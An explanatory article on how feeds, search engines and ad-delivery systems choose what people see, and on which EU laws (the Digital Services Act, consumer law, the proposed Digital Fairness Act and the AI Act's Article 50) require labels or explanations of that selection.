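# Labeling AI-chosen content in feeds, ads and search rankings

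## What does it mean for an AI system to choose what someone sees?

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for a person, as in a social media feed, a shop page or a list of suggested videos. Search engines and advertising platforms use closely related software. Most of these systems now use machine learning to predict, from records of past behavior, how a person will react to an item, and they order items largely by those predictions. Employees decide what the software should predict, how much each prediction counts and what to exclude, but the software typically determines which items each person sees.

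Platforms already label some of what people see. A sponsorship label, such as "Ad" or "Sponsored", means that someone paid for the item to appear. A generated-content label means that AI made or altered the item. A selection label means that an AI system chose the item for this person. Whether people need selection labels depends partly on what that choice involves, so it helps to look at how AI systems choose what appears in a feed, a search and an ad.

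### How a feed picks a post

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed, which makes that feed unusually easy to describe. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with the code, the system assembles a feed like this:

1. It gathers candidates. One component collects recent posts from accounts the person follows. Another searches everyone else's posts: it turns the person's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers match the person's best.
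2. It filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, blocked authors and muted words.
3. It predicts reactions. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes in what the person has liked, answered and shared. For each remaining post it puts out a separate probability for each of many actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post.
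4. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total.

The central formula is short:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \text{weight}_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code, describes a system that scores a few thousand candidates, keeps 50, and shows the user 35 of those.

In August 2026, X published the weights it was actually using. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. The table applies these weights to two posts that one person might be shown. The probabilities are invented.

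| Predicted action | Weight | Photo from a museum the person follows | Stranger's post picking an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 5% → 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 6% → 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% → 0.020 | 0.5% → 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0% → 0 | 0.02% → −0.047 |
| Sum | | 0.170 | 0.378 |
| After the discount for strangers (× 0.75) | | 0.170 | 0.284 |

The argument ranks above the photo, even though the person is four times as likely to like the photo. This is because somebody at X decided that a likely reply should count ten times as much as an equally likely like, not because anyone there has an opinion about either post.

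Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will act. The number of likes or reports a post has already collected doesn't enter the sum. When the code came out, people divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a correction explaining how the weights work the next day, as Antipov recounts. A report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so it needs a huge weight to have a noticeable effect on the sum.

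After computing the sum, the system marks down repeated posts by the same author, applies the discount for accounts the person doesn't follow, and reorders the list so that neighboring posts differ. Platforms also change the weights frequently, so any notice that quoted the formula would need constant revision. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* noted these frequent changes in discussing an earlier release of the code in 2023. By early December 2026 the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release.

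Other feeds follow the same outline but respond to different user actions. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*, ran experiments on three platforms to see which actions changed the homepage. On YouTube, likes and plain watching had the strongest effect. Reddit's feed depended almost entirely on which communities a user had joined. X showed only low to moderate personalization, mostly in response to following accounts, though those tests predate its current system. So "an AI system chose this for you" can describe a feed built from years of inferred interests, or one that mostly reflects subscriptions the person chose.

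### How a search engine ranks results

Search uses the same stages, plus one more input, the query. The engine pulls pages from its index that match the words or meaning of the query. Models then estimate how well each page answers it, using signals such as the page's text, the links that point to it, its age, and the searcher's language and location. The engine sorts the pages by the combined estimate. A shop's search box works similarly, but its models may predict whether the person will buy a product, and the shop may include its profit margin or stock levels in the score.

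The query matters for labeling because it gives the person more say in what they see. Two people who type "pharmacy" in different cities get different lists, but two neighbors who type the name of a chemical element may get nearly the same one. In the neighbors' case, software ordered the results without choosing them for anyone in particular, so it would be wrong to label them as selected for a particular person.

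### How an ad finds its viewer

In ad targeting, an advertiser chooses who may see an ad, such as women over 40 or people who have visited its website. In ad delivery, the platform's automated system chooses which of those eligible people do see it. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), both steps shape an ad's final audience at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

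Delivery works by auction. Each time a slot opens on someone's screen, the platform compares all the ads for which that person is eligible. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

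In another example with invented numbers, a shoe shop bids $4.00 per response to its ad, and a clinic offering free blood-pressure checks bids $1.50. The system predicts a 1% chance that a woman opening her feed will respond to the shoes and a 4% chance that she will respond to the check. Leaving quality scores aside, the shoes come to 4.00 × 0.01 = 0.040 and the check to 1.50 × 0.04 = 0.060, so she sees the check, although the clinic bid less than half as much. Her neighbor has a predicted response of 3% to the shoes and 1% to the check, which gives 0.120 against 0.015, so he sees the shoes. Both advertisers asked only for "adults in this city", and the system chose which ad each person saw.

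That matters because delivery does not always spread ads evenly over the people the advertiser named, as Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*. The researchers bought ads as ordinary customers, spending more than $8,500, and held constant everything an advertiser controls except the ad itself. In the employment tests, they advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different photographs, to the same audience, with the same bidding strategy and over the same 24 hours. Everyone eligible to see the lumberjack ad was therefore eligible to see the taxi ad, and all the ads faced the same rival bidders.

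Facebook reported the gender of the people each ad reached but not their race. The researchers therefore uploaded North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, and inferred race from the regions where each ad appeared.

Ads with identical targeting reached different audiences. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for ads for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

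Ali and colleagues tested whether the system had simply learned from who clicked. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so that viewers saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. When the target was all US users, the two sets of blank-looking ads still went to different audiences, about 60% men for one and 45% for the other. Viewers couldn't see the difference between the pictures, so the more likely cause is software that classified the images before anyone reacted. Budget also affected who saw an ad. With the ad held fixed, a very low daily budget reached an audience over 55% male and a high one reached an audience under 45% male, apparently because women cost more to reach.

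The seven-year-old experiment covers one set of ads on one platform, and the researchers had asked Facebook to optimize the job ads for clicks. Meta has since changed its system. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it adjusts bids on housing ads so that the audience looks more like the eligible population. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one with that correction and one without, and used 18 of the pairs to measure differences by race. In all 18, more than 10% of the uncorrected ad's showings would have had to go to a different racial group to match their estimate of the eligible population's racial mix. With the correction, that share fell below 10% in every pair. The correction also cut the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12.02%.

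Meta says it applies the same system to job and credit ads, but the correction had a much smaller effect on them. With no correction, a hair-product ad went to an audience that was 60–65% Black. That share fell to 43–44% when the researchers declared it a housing ad, but only to 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit ad. *Into the Unknown* (2026) still treats skewed delivery as a risk inherent in predicted relevance and competition between bidders, and notes that Meta's fix applies only on Meta's own platforms.

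Meta's models set the bids, the action rates and the quality scores, and Meta shows none of them to the advertiser. This may be the important detail in this research for labeling. If the woman with the blood-pressure ad called the clinic and asked why she got it, the clinic could tell her that it had asked for adults in the city, but it couldn't tell her about the 4%.

Advertisers may soon know even less. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told shareholders in 2025 that he wanted a business to state its objective and what it would pay per result, connect a bank account, and leave everything else to Meta, according to eWeek's *Meta to Fully Automate Ad Creation in 'Redefinition' of Industry, Says Zuckerberg*. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026* relayed an earlier Wall Street Journal report that Meta aimed to let brands create and target ads entirely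 with its AI tools by the end of 2026. Advertisers would do hardly any targeting themselves in such a campaign, so nearly all of the selection would happen in delivery.

### Who paid, what chose, and for whom

A label on the blood-pressure ad could separately state who paid for the ad, what selected it, and whose interest the selection served.

The clinic paid for the ad, but the platform's delivery system chose to show it to this woman, based on a prediction about her. She may catch a dangerous condition early, and the clinic may gain a patient. The platform also benefits, because at these bids it expects to earn six cents each time it shows the ad for the check, compared with four cents for the shoe ad. It is hard to tell from the score of 0.060 whose interest the choice served, because the score combines only a price and a probability of response.

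A high probability of response isn't evidence that an ad benefits the person who sees it. Singh (2020), in *Special Delivery*, points out that companies call an ad relevant when a person's profile suggests interest, but the profile can equally well expose a weakness. Her examples include a media agency's 2013 study of the hours when American women feel least attractive, which the agency offered as a guide to when to advertise to them. A crash-diet ad might get its 4% probability of response by reaching people with such a weakness. Checking whether an ad has the benefit a company claims requires evidence from outside the auction.

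The woman can learn from the word "Sponsored" only that someone paid for the ad's spot, not how the ad was selected. The label would be the same if the shoes had won, if the platform had picked the ad at random, or if an employee had chosen it by hand. The stranger's argumentative post on X was selected by much the same calculation, but it needs no sponsorship label because nobody bought the spot.

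Payment can also affect a post's ranking when no one has bought an ad. Twitter's 2023 code included a boost for paying subscribers that could double a post's score among people who didn't follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, cites the researcher Jonathan Stray's point that if the boost counts as paid promotion, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, might require an ad label on those posts. Readers would then learn that someone had paid, but not that a model had scored the post for them.

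### Kinds of label and places to put them

People easily confuse selection labels with generated-content labels, since both might carry the letters "AI". They concern different things, and any combination can occur:

| Item | Did someone pay? | Did AI make it? | Did AI choose it for this person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's ad with a real photograph, placed by auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stranger's handwritten poem in a "For You" feed | No | No | Yes |
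| Friend's AI-made picture in a chronological feed | No | Yes | No |
| AI-written banner that every visitor to a website sees | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ad that a platform's AI both produces and delivers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tag that reads only "AI" on the clinic's photograph would mislead, because most people would think the nurse in it doesn't exist. A selection label has to state that an AI system chose the content.

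It also has to sit somewhere. Platforms disclose facts about selection in at least five places, and EU law already calls for several of them:

- On the item, like the word "Sponsored" above a post. Everyone who looks at the item can see it, but there is room for only a few words.
- On the feed or results page as a whole. The tab name "For You" is a weak version: it conveys that the feed is personal without mentioning what personalized it.
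- Behind a link or in a settings menu. The "Why am I seeing this?" link found on many ads leads to an on-demand explanation, meaning reasons shown only when the person asks.
- In the terms of service, where a company can describe its ranking in general but not why one item reached one person.
- In a public database. Meta's Ad Library lists political ads with their spending and reach, and Imana and colleagues drew nearly 33,000 US ads from it to study how unevenly showings are spread. Code on a public site, such as X's, serves a similar audience of researchers and reporters.

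Where a platform puts an explanation of its ranking determines who learns what. In August 2026, X said it wanted people to be able to work out for themselves "why they see particular content", in a statement quoted by Social Media Today. Along with the code, it released a settings page called "Under the Hood", where users can download a file on how the ranking system has treated their account and posts. The file helps authors who suspect the platform of hiding them. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, a German report on the release, only people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can use the page. Someone who only reads X can see the published weights but not the probabilities that the system multiplied by them to fill her feed.

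## What must platforms in the EU say about ads, feeds and search rankings?

The EU's main rules on this are in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its four articles on how platforms select what people see require a label on each ad, a general explanation of how a feed works, a version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and a public database of ads. None of them requires platforms to label an unpaid post as chosen by an AI system.

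### What has to come with an ad

Article 26 applies to online platforms, meaning services that store material at their users' request and spread it to the public. Social networks, video-sharing sites, marketplaces and app stores are platforms. A streaming service that offers only films it has licensed generally isn't a platform, and neither is a shop that sells only its own stock. Most firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover are exempt.

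For each ad it shows to each person, a platform must let that person identify in real time:

1. that the item is an ad
2. on whose behalf it appears
3. who paid for it, if that is someone else
4. the main parameters that determined who would see it and, where possible, how to change them.

Platforms must clearly mark ads as ads. The parameters only have to be "directly and easily accessible from the advertisement", so a platform can put them behind a link such as "Why am I seeing this?".

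The article therefore covers payment thoroughly, but it is less clear how much platforms must say about what chose the recipient. Article 26 requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" that determined who received the ad. This is the EU's term for the criteria that matter most in a ranking or recommendation, and the wording seems wide enough to include ad delivery as well as ad targeting. The clinic with the free blood-pressure checks asked only for adults in one city, and its ad reached this particular woman because of the platform's 4% prediction. If her explanation lists only her age and city, it leaves out that prediction.

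The act's preamble supports the wider reading. It calls for a meaningful explanation of the logic behind showing the ad. If the platform used profiling, which means automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests, behavior or traits, the explanation should include the main profiling criteria. A platform could probably meet this standard without showing the 4%, for instance by telling the woman that it expected her to respond because of the videos she watches. It is less clear that the platform would have to mention a machine-learning model, since Article 26 doesn't refer to AI or algorithms.

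According to the European Parliament's summary of the act, platforms may not show people ads based on profiling that uses sensitive categories of data, such as health. If the delivery system had used data about the woman's health to arrive at its 4% prediction, the ad would be illegal no matter how fully the platform explained it.

Article 26 also covers posts paid for outside the platform, such as when a brand pays an influencer directly. Platforms must give users a way to declare that a post is commercial and must then show that declaration to everyone who sees the post. A separate regulation adds duties for political ads.

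Article 26 doesn't require platforms to say whose interest the choice of ad served. The woman can learn that the clinic paid for the ad, but the platform doesn't have to tell her that it expected to earn more from it than from the shoe ad.

### What a platform must explain about its feed

Article 27 applies to the recommender systems of the same platforms. The act's definition of these systems includes those that produce search results on the platform, so the article covers YouTube's search results as well as its homepage.

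The platform must set out the main parameters of each system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must name the most significant criteria and explain why some matter more than others. It must also describe any options people have to change the parameters. Where there are several ways to order the feed, the switch between them must be easy to reach from the part of the screen where the ordering happens, though the explanation can stay in the terms and conditions, which few people open.

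For X's "For You" feed, a compliant paragraph might explain that the system ranks posts by how likely the reader is to react to them, that a reply counts for more than a like, and why X designed it that way. It wouldn't need to include the weights, or the predictions about one reader that put the stranger's argument above the museum's photo.

Article 27 is more naturally read as requiring platforms to explain how the system works, leaving them to decide whether to give reasons for individual posts. Its second paragraph requires the main parameters to explain why the platform suggests certain information "to the recipient of the service", which could mean this recipient and this post. But the parameters appear in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone and so can hardly hold a separate explanation for each person and post.

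People learn different things about payment depending on the ranking. Twitter's 2023 code gave paying subscribers a boost that looks large enough to count as one of the most significant criteria. A platform with such a boost would probably have to describe it in its terms, but not on the boosted posts.

Article 27 requires platforms to give reasons for the relative importance of their ranking parameters. This is the closest it comes to requiring them to disclose whose interest a ranking serves. If a video site ranks mainly by predicted viewing time, a candid reason would be that longer viewing sells more ads, but the site could instead write that viewing time shows what people enjoy. Both may be true, and Article 27 doesn't oblige the site to mention the first.

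Enforcement of Article 27 has mostly concerned shopping platforms. In June 2025 the European Commission, which supervises the largest services, made commitments from AliExpress binding, including one to give clearer information about its recommender systems. It opened proceedings against Temu in October 2024 and Shein in February 2026. In both cases it is examining whether the company properly discloses the main parameters of its recommender systems and offers an easily accessible alternative without profiling. Opening proceedings isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

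The largest services must also pay for an independent audit every year, which checks their compliance with Article 27 among other duties. An auditor can fairly easily confirm that the terms list the parameters in plain language. Checking that the list is accurate is much harder, and takes experiments like those of Habib and colleagues on which actions change a person's homepage. If a platform's terms gave equal prominence to likes and subscriptions, such a test could show that only one of them had much effect. There is too little evidence of this kind to assume that the descriptions platforms publish are either accurate or inaccurate.

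### A feed that doesn't use profiling

Article 38 applies only to very large platforms and search engines, which are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated for stricter duties. They must offer at least one option that does not use profiling for each of their recommender systems. On a social network, this is usually a chronological list of posts from accounts the person follows.

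Article 38 gives people a control but doesn't require the platform to explain, where the control appears, how the options differ. Someone who sees a tab marked "Following" next to one marked "For You" may infer that the second works differently. It also isn't always clear what counts as non-profiled. EU data protection law lists location among the personal aspects that profiling can analyze, so it's arguable whether a search engine that uses the searcher's location to put nearby pharmacies first is showing a profiled list.

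A Dutch court has ruled on how easy it must be to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Both apps had a non-profiled feed, but it was hard to find, and a user who chose it was returned to the profiled feed after closing and reopening the app. In an interim ruling on 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court held that a choice that doesn't last undermines the autonomy the Digital Services Act is meant to protect. It ordered Meta to give Dutch users a direct and simple way to choose the non-profiled feed and to stop overriding their choice, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

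The ruling matters for labels too, because the court judged Meta's switch by what it did for users and didn't accept that having one was enough. A court might likewise object to a platform that puts its explanation in a paragraph of its terms, but it would have weaker grounds, because the act requires the switch to be easy to reach and doesn't require that of the explanation.

### The public record of ads

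Very large platforms and search engines that show ads must also keep a searchable public database of them under Article 39. Each ad stays there while it runs and for a year after its last showing. The entry must contain:

- the ad itself, with its product or subject
- on whose behalf it ran, and who paid if that was someone else
- the dates it ran
- whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups, and the main parameters used to include or exclude people
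- the total number of people it reached, with a breakdown by country for the groups it targeted.

The ad database is for researchers, reporters and regulators. The woman who saw the clinic's ad could look it up, but she would find nothing about herself in the entry, because the act bars personal data about viewers from the database.

The entry also covers less of the selection than Article 26 does. Article 39 requires it to state which groups the ad was intended for, but not how the platform's system chose among the eligible people. Ali and colleagues ran job ads with identical targeting, and a database with only the required fields would list the same parameters for each ad. It wouldn't have to show how much the ads' audiences differed, because the breakdown by group covers only groups that the advertiser targeted.

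The Commission has enforced this article more forcefully than the others. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the act: the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, and shortcomings in its ad database. The Commission found that the database lacked the content and topic of ads and the legal entity that had paid for them. Long processing delays also made it harder to use. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

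TikTok avoided a fine over similar problems. In May 2025, the Commission told the company that its ad database gave too little information about what ads contained, whom they targeted and who paid for them. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok to show ads in full, including their links, add new information within 24 hours and disclose the targeting criteria advertisers choose.

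The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to make it clearer how well large platforms' precautions prevent their ad systems from harming people, which better databases don't necessarily reveal. It also finds that advertisers and publishers still know too little to decide where to spend their money. That judgment covers the whole advertising market, so it doesn't show that the label on each ad has failed, but it suggests that the companies with the most to gain from understanding ad delivery still can't see much of it.

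### Search results and paid placement

Articles 26 and 27 of the act apply to online platforms, a category separate from general search engines such as Google Search and Bing. Unlike Articles 38 and 39, Article 27 doesn't name very large search engines. Google therefore has no duty under Article 27 to publish the main parameters of its web search, although YouTube, which Google owns, must publish them for its own search box. The rules for web search come from older laws.

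The broadest of these is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, the EU's general law against misleading or pressuring consumers. Its annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. Since May 2022 the list has included providing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments made specifically to rank a product higher. The ban covers search engines as well as marketplaces. While the change was still a proposal, the European Parliament described it as clarifying the existing ban on hidden advertising.

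The second half of the entry also covers payments that aren't for ads in the usual sense. If a hotel agrees to pay a booking site a higher commission in return for a better position, the site has to disclose the payment, even though the listing looks like all the others.

The same directive covers ranking criteria for unpaid results. Services that let consumers search for products from different sellers, such as marketplaces and comparison sites, must give them general information on the main parameters of the ranking and their relative importance. This information must be in a section that people can reach directly and easily from the results page, which makes it better placed than the disclosure in Article 27. If a marketplace gave heavy weight to its own profit on each sale, that should appear there, and shoppers could see that the ranking partly served the marketplace's interest.

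General search engines are exempt from that duty because a third law already covered them. Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, is meant to help the businesses that appear in rankings. Marketplaces, app stores and booking sites must give the main ranking parameters, and the reasons for their relative importance, in their terms for business users. Search engines must publish a description of their main parameters that anyone can read. All of these services must also explain whether businesses can pay to influence their ranking and what effect that has. They don't have to reveal their algorithms or details that would help people manipulate the results. A search engine's description covers how it treats websites, so it won't explain to a searcher why a particular list of results appeared.

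In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal that regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, on the grounds that newer laws cover most of the same matter. The Parliament and the Council must adopt the repeal before it can take effect. In its outlook for 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing described the package as in its initial stages and open to change, so it is worth checking whether Article 5 is still in force before relying on it.

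For most services, repeal would make little difference to what the public can read. Marketplaces would still have their duties under consumer law and Article 27. Web search is the exception, because Article 27 doesn't cover it and consumer law exempts it on the assumption that Article 5 applies. Without Article 5 or a replacement, no rule described here would clearly require a general search engine to publish its main ranking criteria.

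The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the most powerful digital companies, would fill only part of the gap. It requires them to rank their own services and other companies' on transparent and fair terms. In July 2026 the European Commission found in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search breaks this rule by favoring Alphabet's own services, including comparison shopping and flights. The remedy is a fairer ranking, which doesn't involve telling searchers how the ranking works.

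### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that a separate enforcement reform would allow fines for breaches of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

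The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would mostly keep the existing rules on ranking. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, so that one text applies across the EU instead of 27 national versions. According to its explanatory memorandum, the provisions on misleading omissions and the list of banned practices carry over in substance. Those parts of the directive include the duty to explain product rankings and the ban on undisclosed paid results, so both should remain.

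Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the text would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which they see as writing down an existing interpretation. Under the rules on misleading omissions, a company may not leave out information that the average consumer needs to make such a decision. A consumer group could therefore argue that a platform misleads people if it hides how it fills their feed, because they are deciding whether to keep scrolling. The group would have to show that the information would change what the average person does, which is a matter for experiments as much as legal argument.

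The main provisions on personalization are bans. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 would ban profiling-based ads if the trader is reasonably certain that it is addressing a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data. This would extend to other traders the limits that platforms already face. Article 13 would ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect more data to find out.

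In its impact assessment, the Commission had favored a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities in general, but according to the blog, Article 12 contains no such ban. The broader ban might have covered a crash-diet ad shown to adults at the hours when they feel worst about their bodies. Such an ad might still be illegal, because other parts of the proposal prohibit unfair practices in general terms, but an authority would have to argue this case by case.

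Influencers would face stricter rules on labeling sponsorship. They would have to label each commercial post "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" and, on platforms, use the declaration tool that the Digital Services Act already requires.

The proposal also addresses feeds that are hard to leave, but less strictly than the Commission has with TikTok. On 6 February 2026 the Commission told TikTok that, in its preliminary view, the app's design breaks the Digital Services Act. It objected to the infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender system, and said TikTok hadn't properly assessed or reduced the risk of compulsive use. It suggested changes including phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system. None of these changes is a disclosure, and a notice saying "AI chose this video" wouldn't have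 met the objection. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

Article 17 of the new proposal would mainly require companies to let users turn off features such as autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that this leaves the work to users, as cookie banners did. She writes for European Digital Rights, a campaign group that had pressed for a stronger law. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. Because that figure covers only respondents who already favored regulation, it is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

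### AI agents that buy things

The proposal's most interesting disclosure rule concerns software that makes purchases. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the law firm William Fry, explains how it would work. (The rule is in Article 26 of the proposal, which has nothing to do with Article 26 of the Digital Services Act.)

When people first use such an agent, they would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, such as those above a certain price, or none. They could change this choice at any time. But if the company behind the agent earns anything from suggesting a particular purchase, or has another conflict of interest because of its ties to the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the person's confirmation, even if they had turned confirmations off.

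Suppose someone asks an agent to replace his running shoes for up to €100 without checking back. The agent can buy a pair if its provider makes its money from subscriptions and has no tie to any shop. But if the provider earns a commission from the chosen shop, the agent has to stop, tell him about the commission and wait. Lawyers at William Fry describe this as a duty of loyalty turned into a product specification.

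This rule comes much closer than the Digital Services Act to requiring a statement of whose interest a choice serves. But it covers only software that can take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, and it leaves out financial services. It would not cover a feed that ranks posts by what will earn the platform most, because the feed doesn't conclude contracts for anyone. If most agents turn out to depend on commissions, people will see the notice at nearly every purchase and may come to approve it as automatically as they accept cookies. However, providers who want to offer uninterrupted shopping would have a reason to give up commissions, which might help buyers more than the notice itself.

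### One post, one ad and one search result

The table applies the rules, except the new proposal, to three items: the stranger's argumentative post in X's "For You" feed, the clinic's ad on Instagram, and an unpaid Google Search result for "pharmacy". The duty marked with an asterisk comes from Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation and applies only while that regulation is in force.

| | Post on X | Clinic's ad on Instagram | Pharmacy in Google Search |
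|---|---|---|---|
| What must the person be told with the item? | Nothing, unless the post is commercial | That it is an ad, who it is for, who paid and, at least behind a link, the main parameters | Nothing, unless someone paid for the result or its position |
| What must be available elsewhere? | The feed's main parameters, in the terms and conditions | An entry in the public ad database | A public description of the main ranking parameters* |
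| Must there be a non-profiled option? | Yes, for the feed | Not under Article 38 for the ad itself, though the person must learn how to change the parameters where that is possible | Yes, for the search results |
| Does the person learn who paid? | Only if the post is commercial, or in general terms if payment is a main parameter | Yes | Yes, if anyone did |
| Does the person learn what made the choice? | Only how the feed works in general | In part: the main parameters for this ad, with no clear duty to mention AI | Only how the ranking works in general* |
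| Does the person learn whose interest it served? | No | No | No |

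## Why does the EU AI Act not require a label on AI-chosen content?

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers telling people when AI is involved, but it doesn't require a label on content that AI has chosen. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

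The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 50*, sets four duties. Some fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses the system professionally. All four have exceptions for fighting crime.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What triggers it | What people must be able to learn | Does ranking a feed trigger it? |
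|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | An AI system meant to interact directly with people | That they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious | No, in the Commission's view |
| 50(2) | Provider | An AI system that generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text | That AI made or altered the content, through a machine-readable mark and a way to detect it | No |
| 50(3) | Deployer | An AI system that infers emotions or sorts people into categories from biometric data | That the system is operating | Only if the feed uses such a system |
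| 50(4) | Deployer | A deep fake, or AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | That AI made or altered it, with an exception for text under human editorial control | No |

The answers in the last column rely largely on the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains its guidelines on Article 50. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The Commission approved their content in July 2026, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's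 24 official languages, so the Commission has probably formally adopted them.

### Does a feed interact with the person scrolling it?

Article 50(1) comes closest to covering a feed. The European Commission applies four tests, and a system must pass all of them:

1. It is an AI system, which rules out things like an ordinary out-of-office email.
2. Its provider intends it to interact.
3. The interaction is direct, without a human passing messages between the person and the software.
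4. It interacts with human beings, and not only with other machines.

A feed like X's easily passes the first test and has human users, but it must also interact with them for Article 50(1) to apply. The Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange of information or actions "with a genuine conversational or responsive character". Chatbots, voice assistants and robotic pets qualify. The Commission's examples of systems outside Article 50(1) include recommender systems, spam filters, and AI search that retrieves information without generating or modifying content.

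This may not be right for a feed that responds to every swipe. Suppose someone opens a short-video app, swipes past a cooking clip after two seconds and watches a football clip twice, and the app then shows another football clip. Under the Commission's definition, a person's input can be a physical action, the system's response can be any type of content, and a single prompt with a single reply is enough. The exchange usually happens in or near real time. The app fits all of this. It doesn't hold a conversation, but the definition requires a "conversational or responsive" character, and the app is responsive.

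The Commission could reply that the app only records what users do. It excludes systems that just collect data passively or that take one-time feedback, as a spam filter does. Clicking "not spam" may train the filter, but the person clicking is sorting mail. Similarly, someone who swipes is choosing a video and may not think about the software that selects the next one. This description is reasonable for a feed that learns slowly from months of likes. It is less convincing for an app that recalculates after each swipe, because swiping is then the main way to steer the system.

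The Commission has a better argument based on the rule's purpose, which is to make people aware of the "artificial, non-human nature of the interacting counterpart" (Article 50(1)). Someone typing to a customer service bot may well believe that a person is answering, but people swiping through videos don't usually imagine a counterpart at all. They may have other false beliefs, for instance that the app shows them everything their friends post, but Article 50(1) isn't aimed at those. The Act's preamble defines transparency more broadly. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), a paper published by a technology industry association, quotes the definition, which includes "appropriate traceability and explainability" as well as awareness that one is dealing with AI. Recommender systems could be more explainable, but Article 50 has no general duty to explain.

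The Commission doesn't spell out this argument, writing only that recommender systems "in principle" don't interact directly with users. But its other examples suggest that the rule's purpose mattered more than the four tests. For example, it also excludes route planners that answer a single request, even though one prompt and one reply can count as an interaction. People are unlikely to mistake a route planner for a person.

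The Commission reads Article 50(1) broadly for AI agents. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, points out that the paragraph covers systems "intended" to interact with people, while the guidelines extend it to agents merely capable of doing so. An agent that emails a hotel, for example, could easily pass for a human assistant. So the Commission has stretched the text where people might mistake software for a person, and applied it narrowly where they probably wouldn't. This policy is sensible, but a court that started from the wording might apply the paragraph differently.

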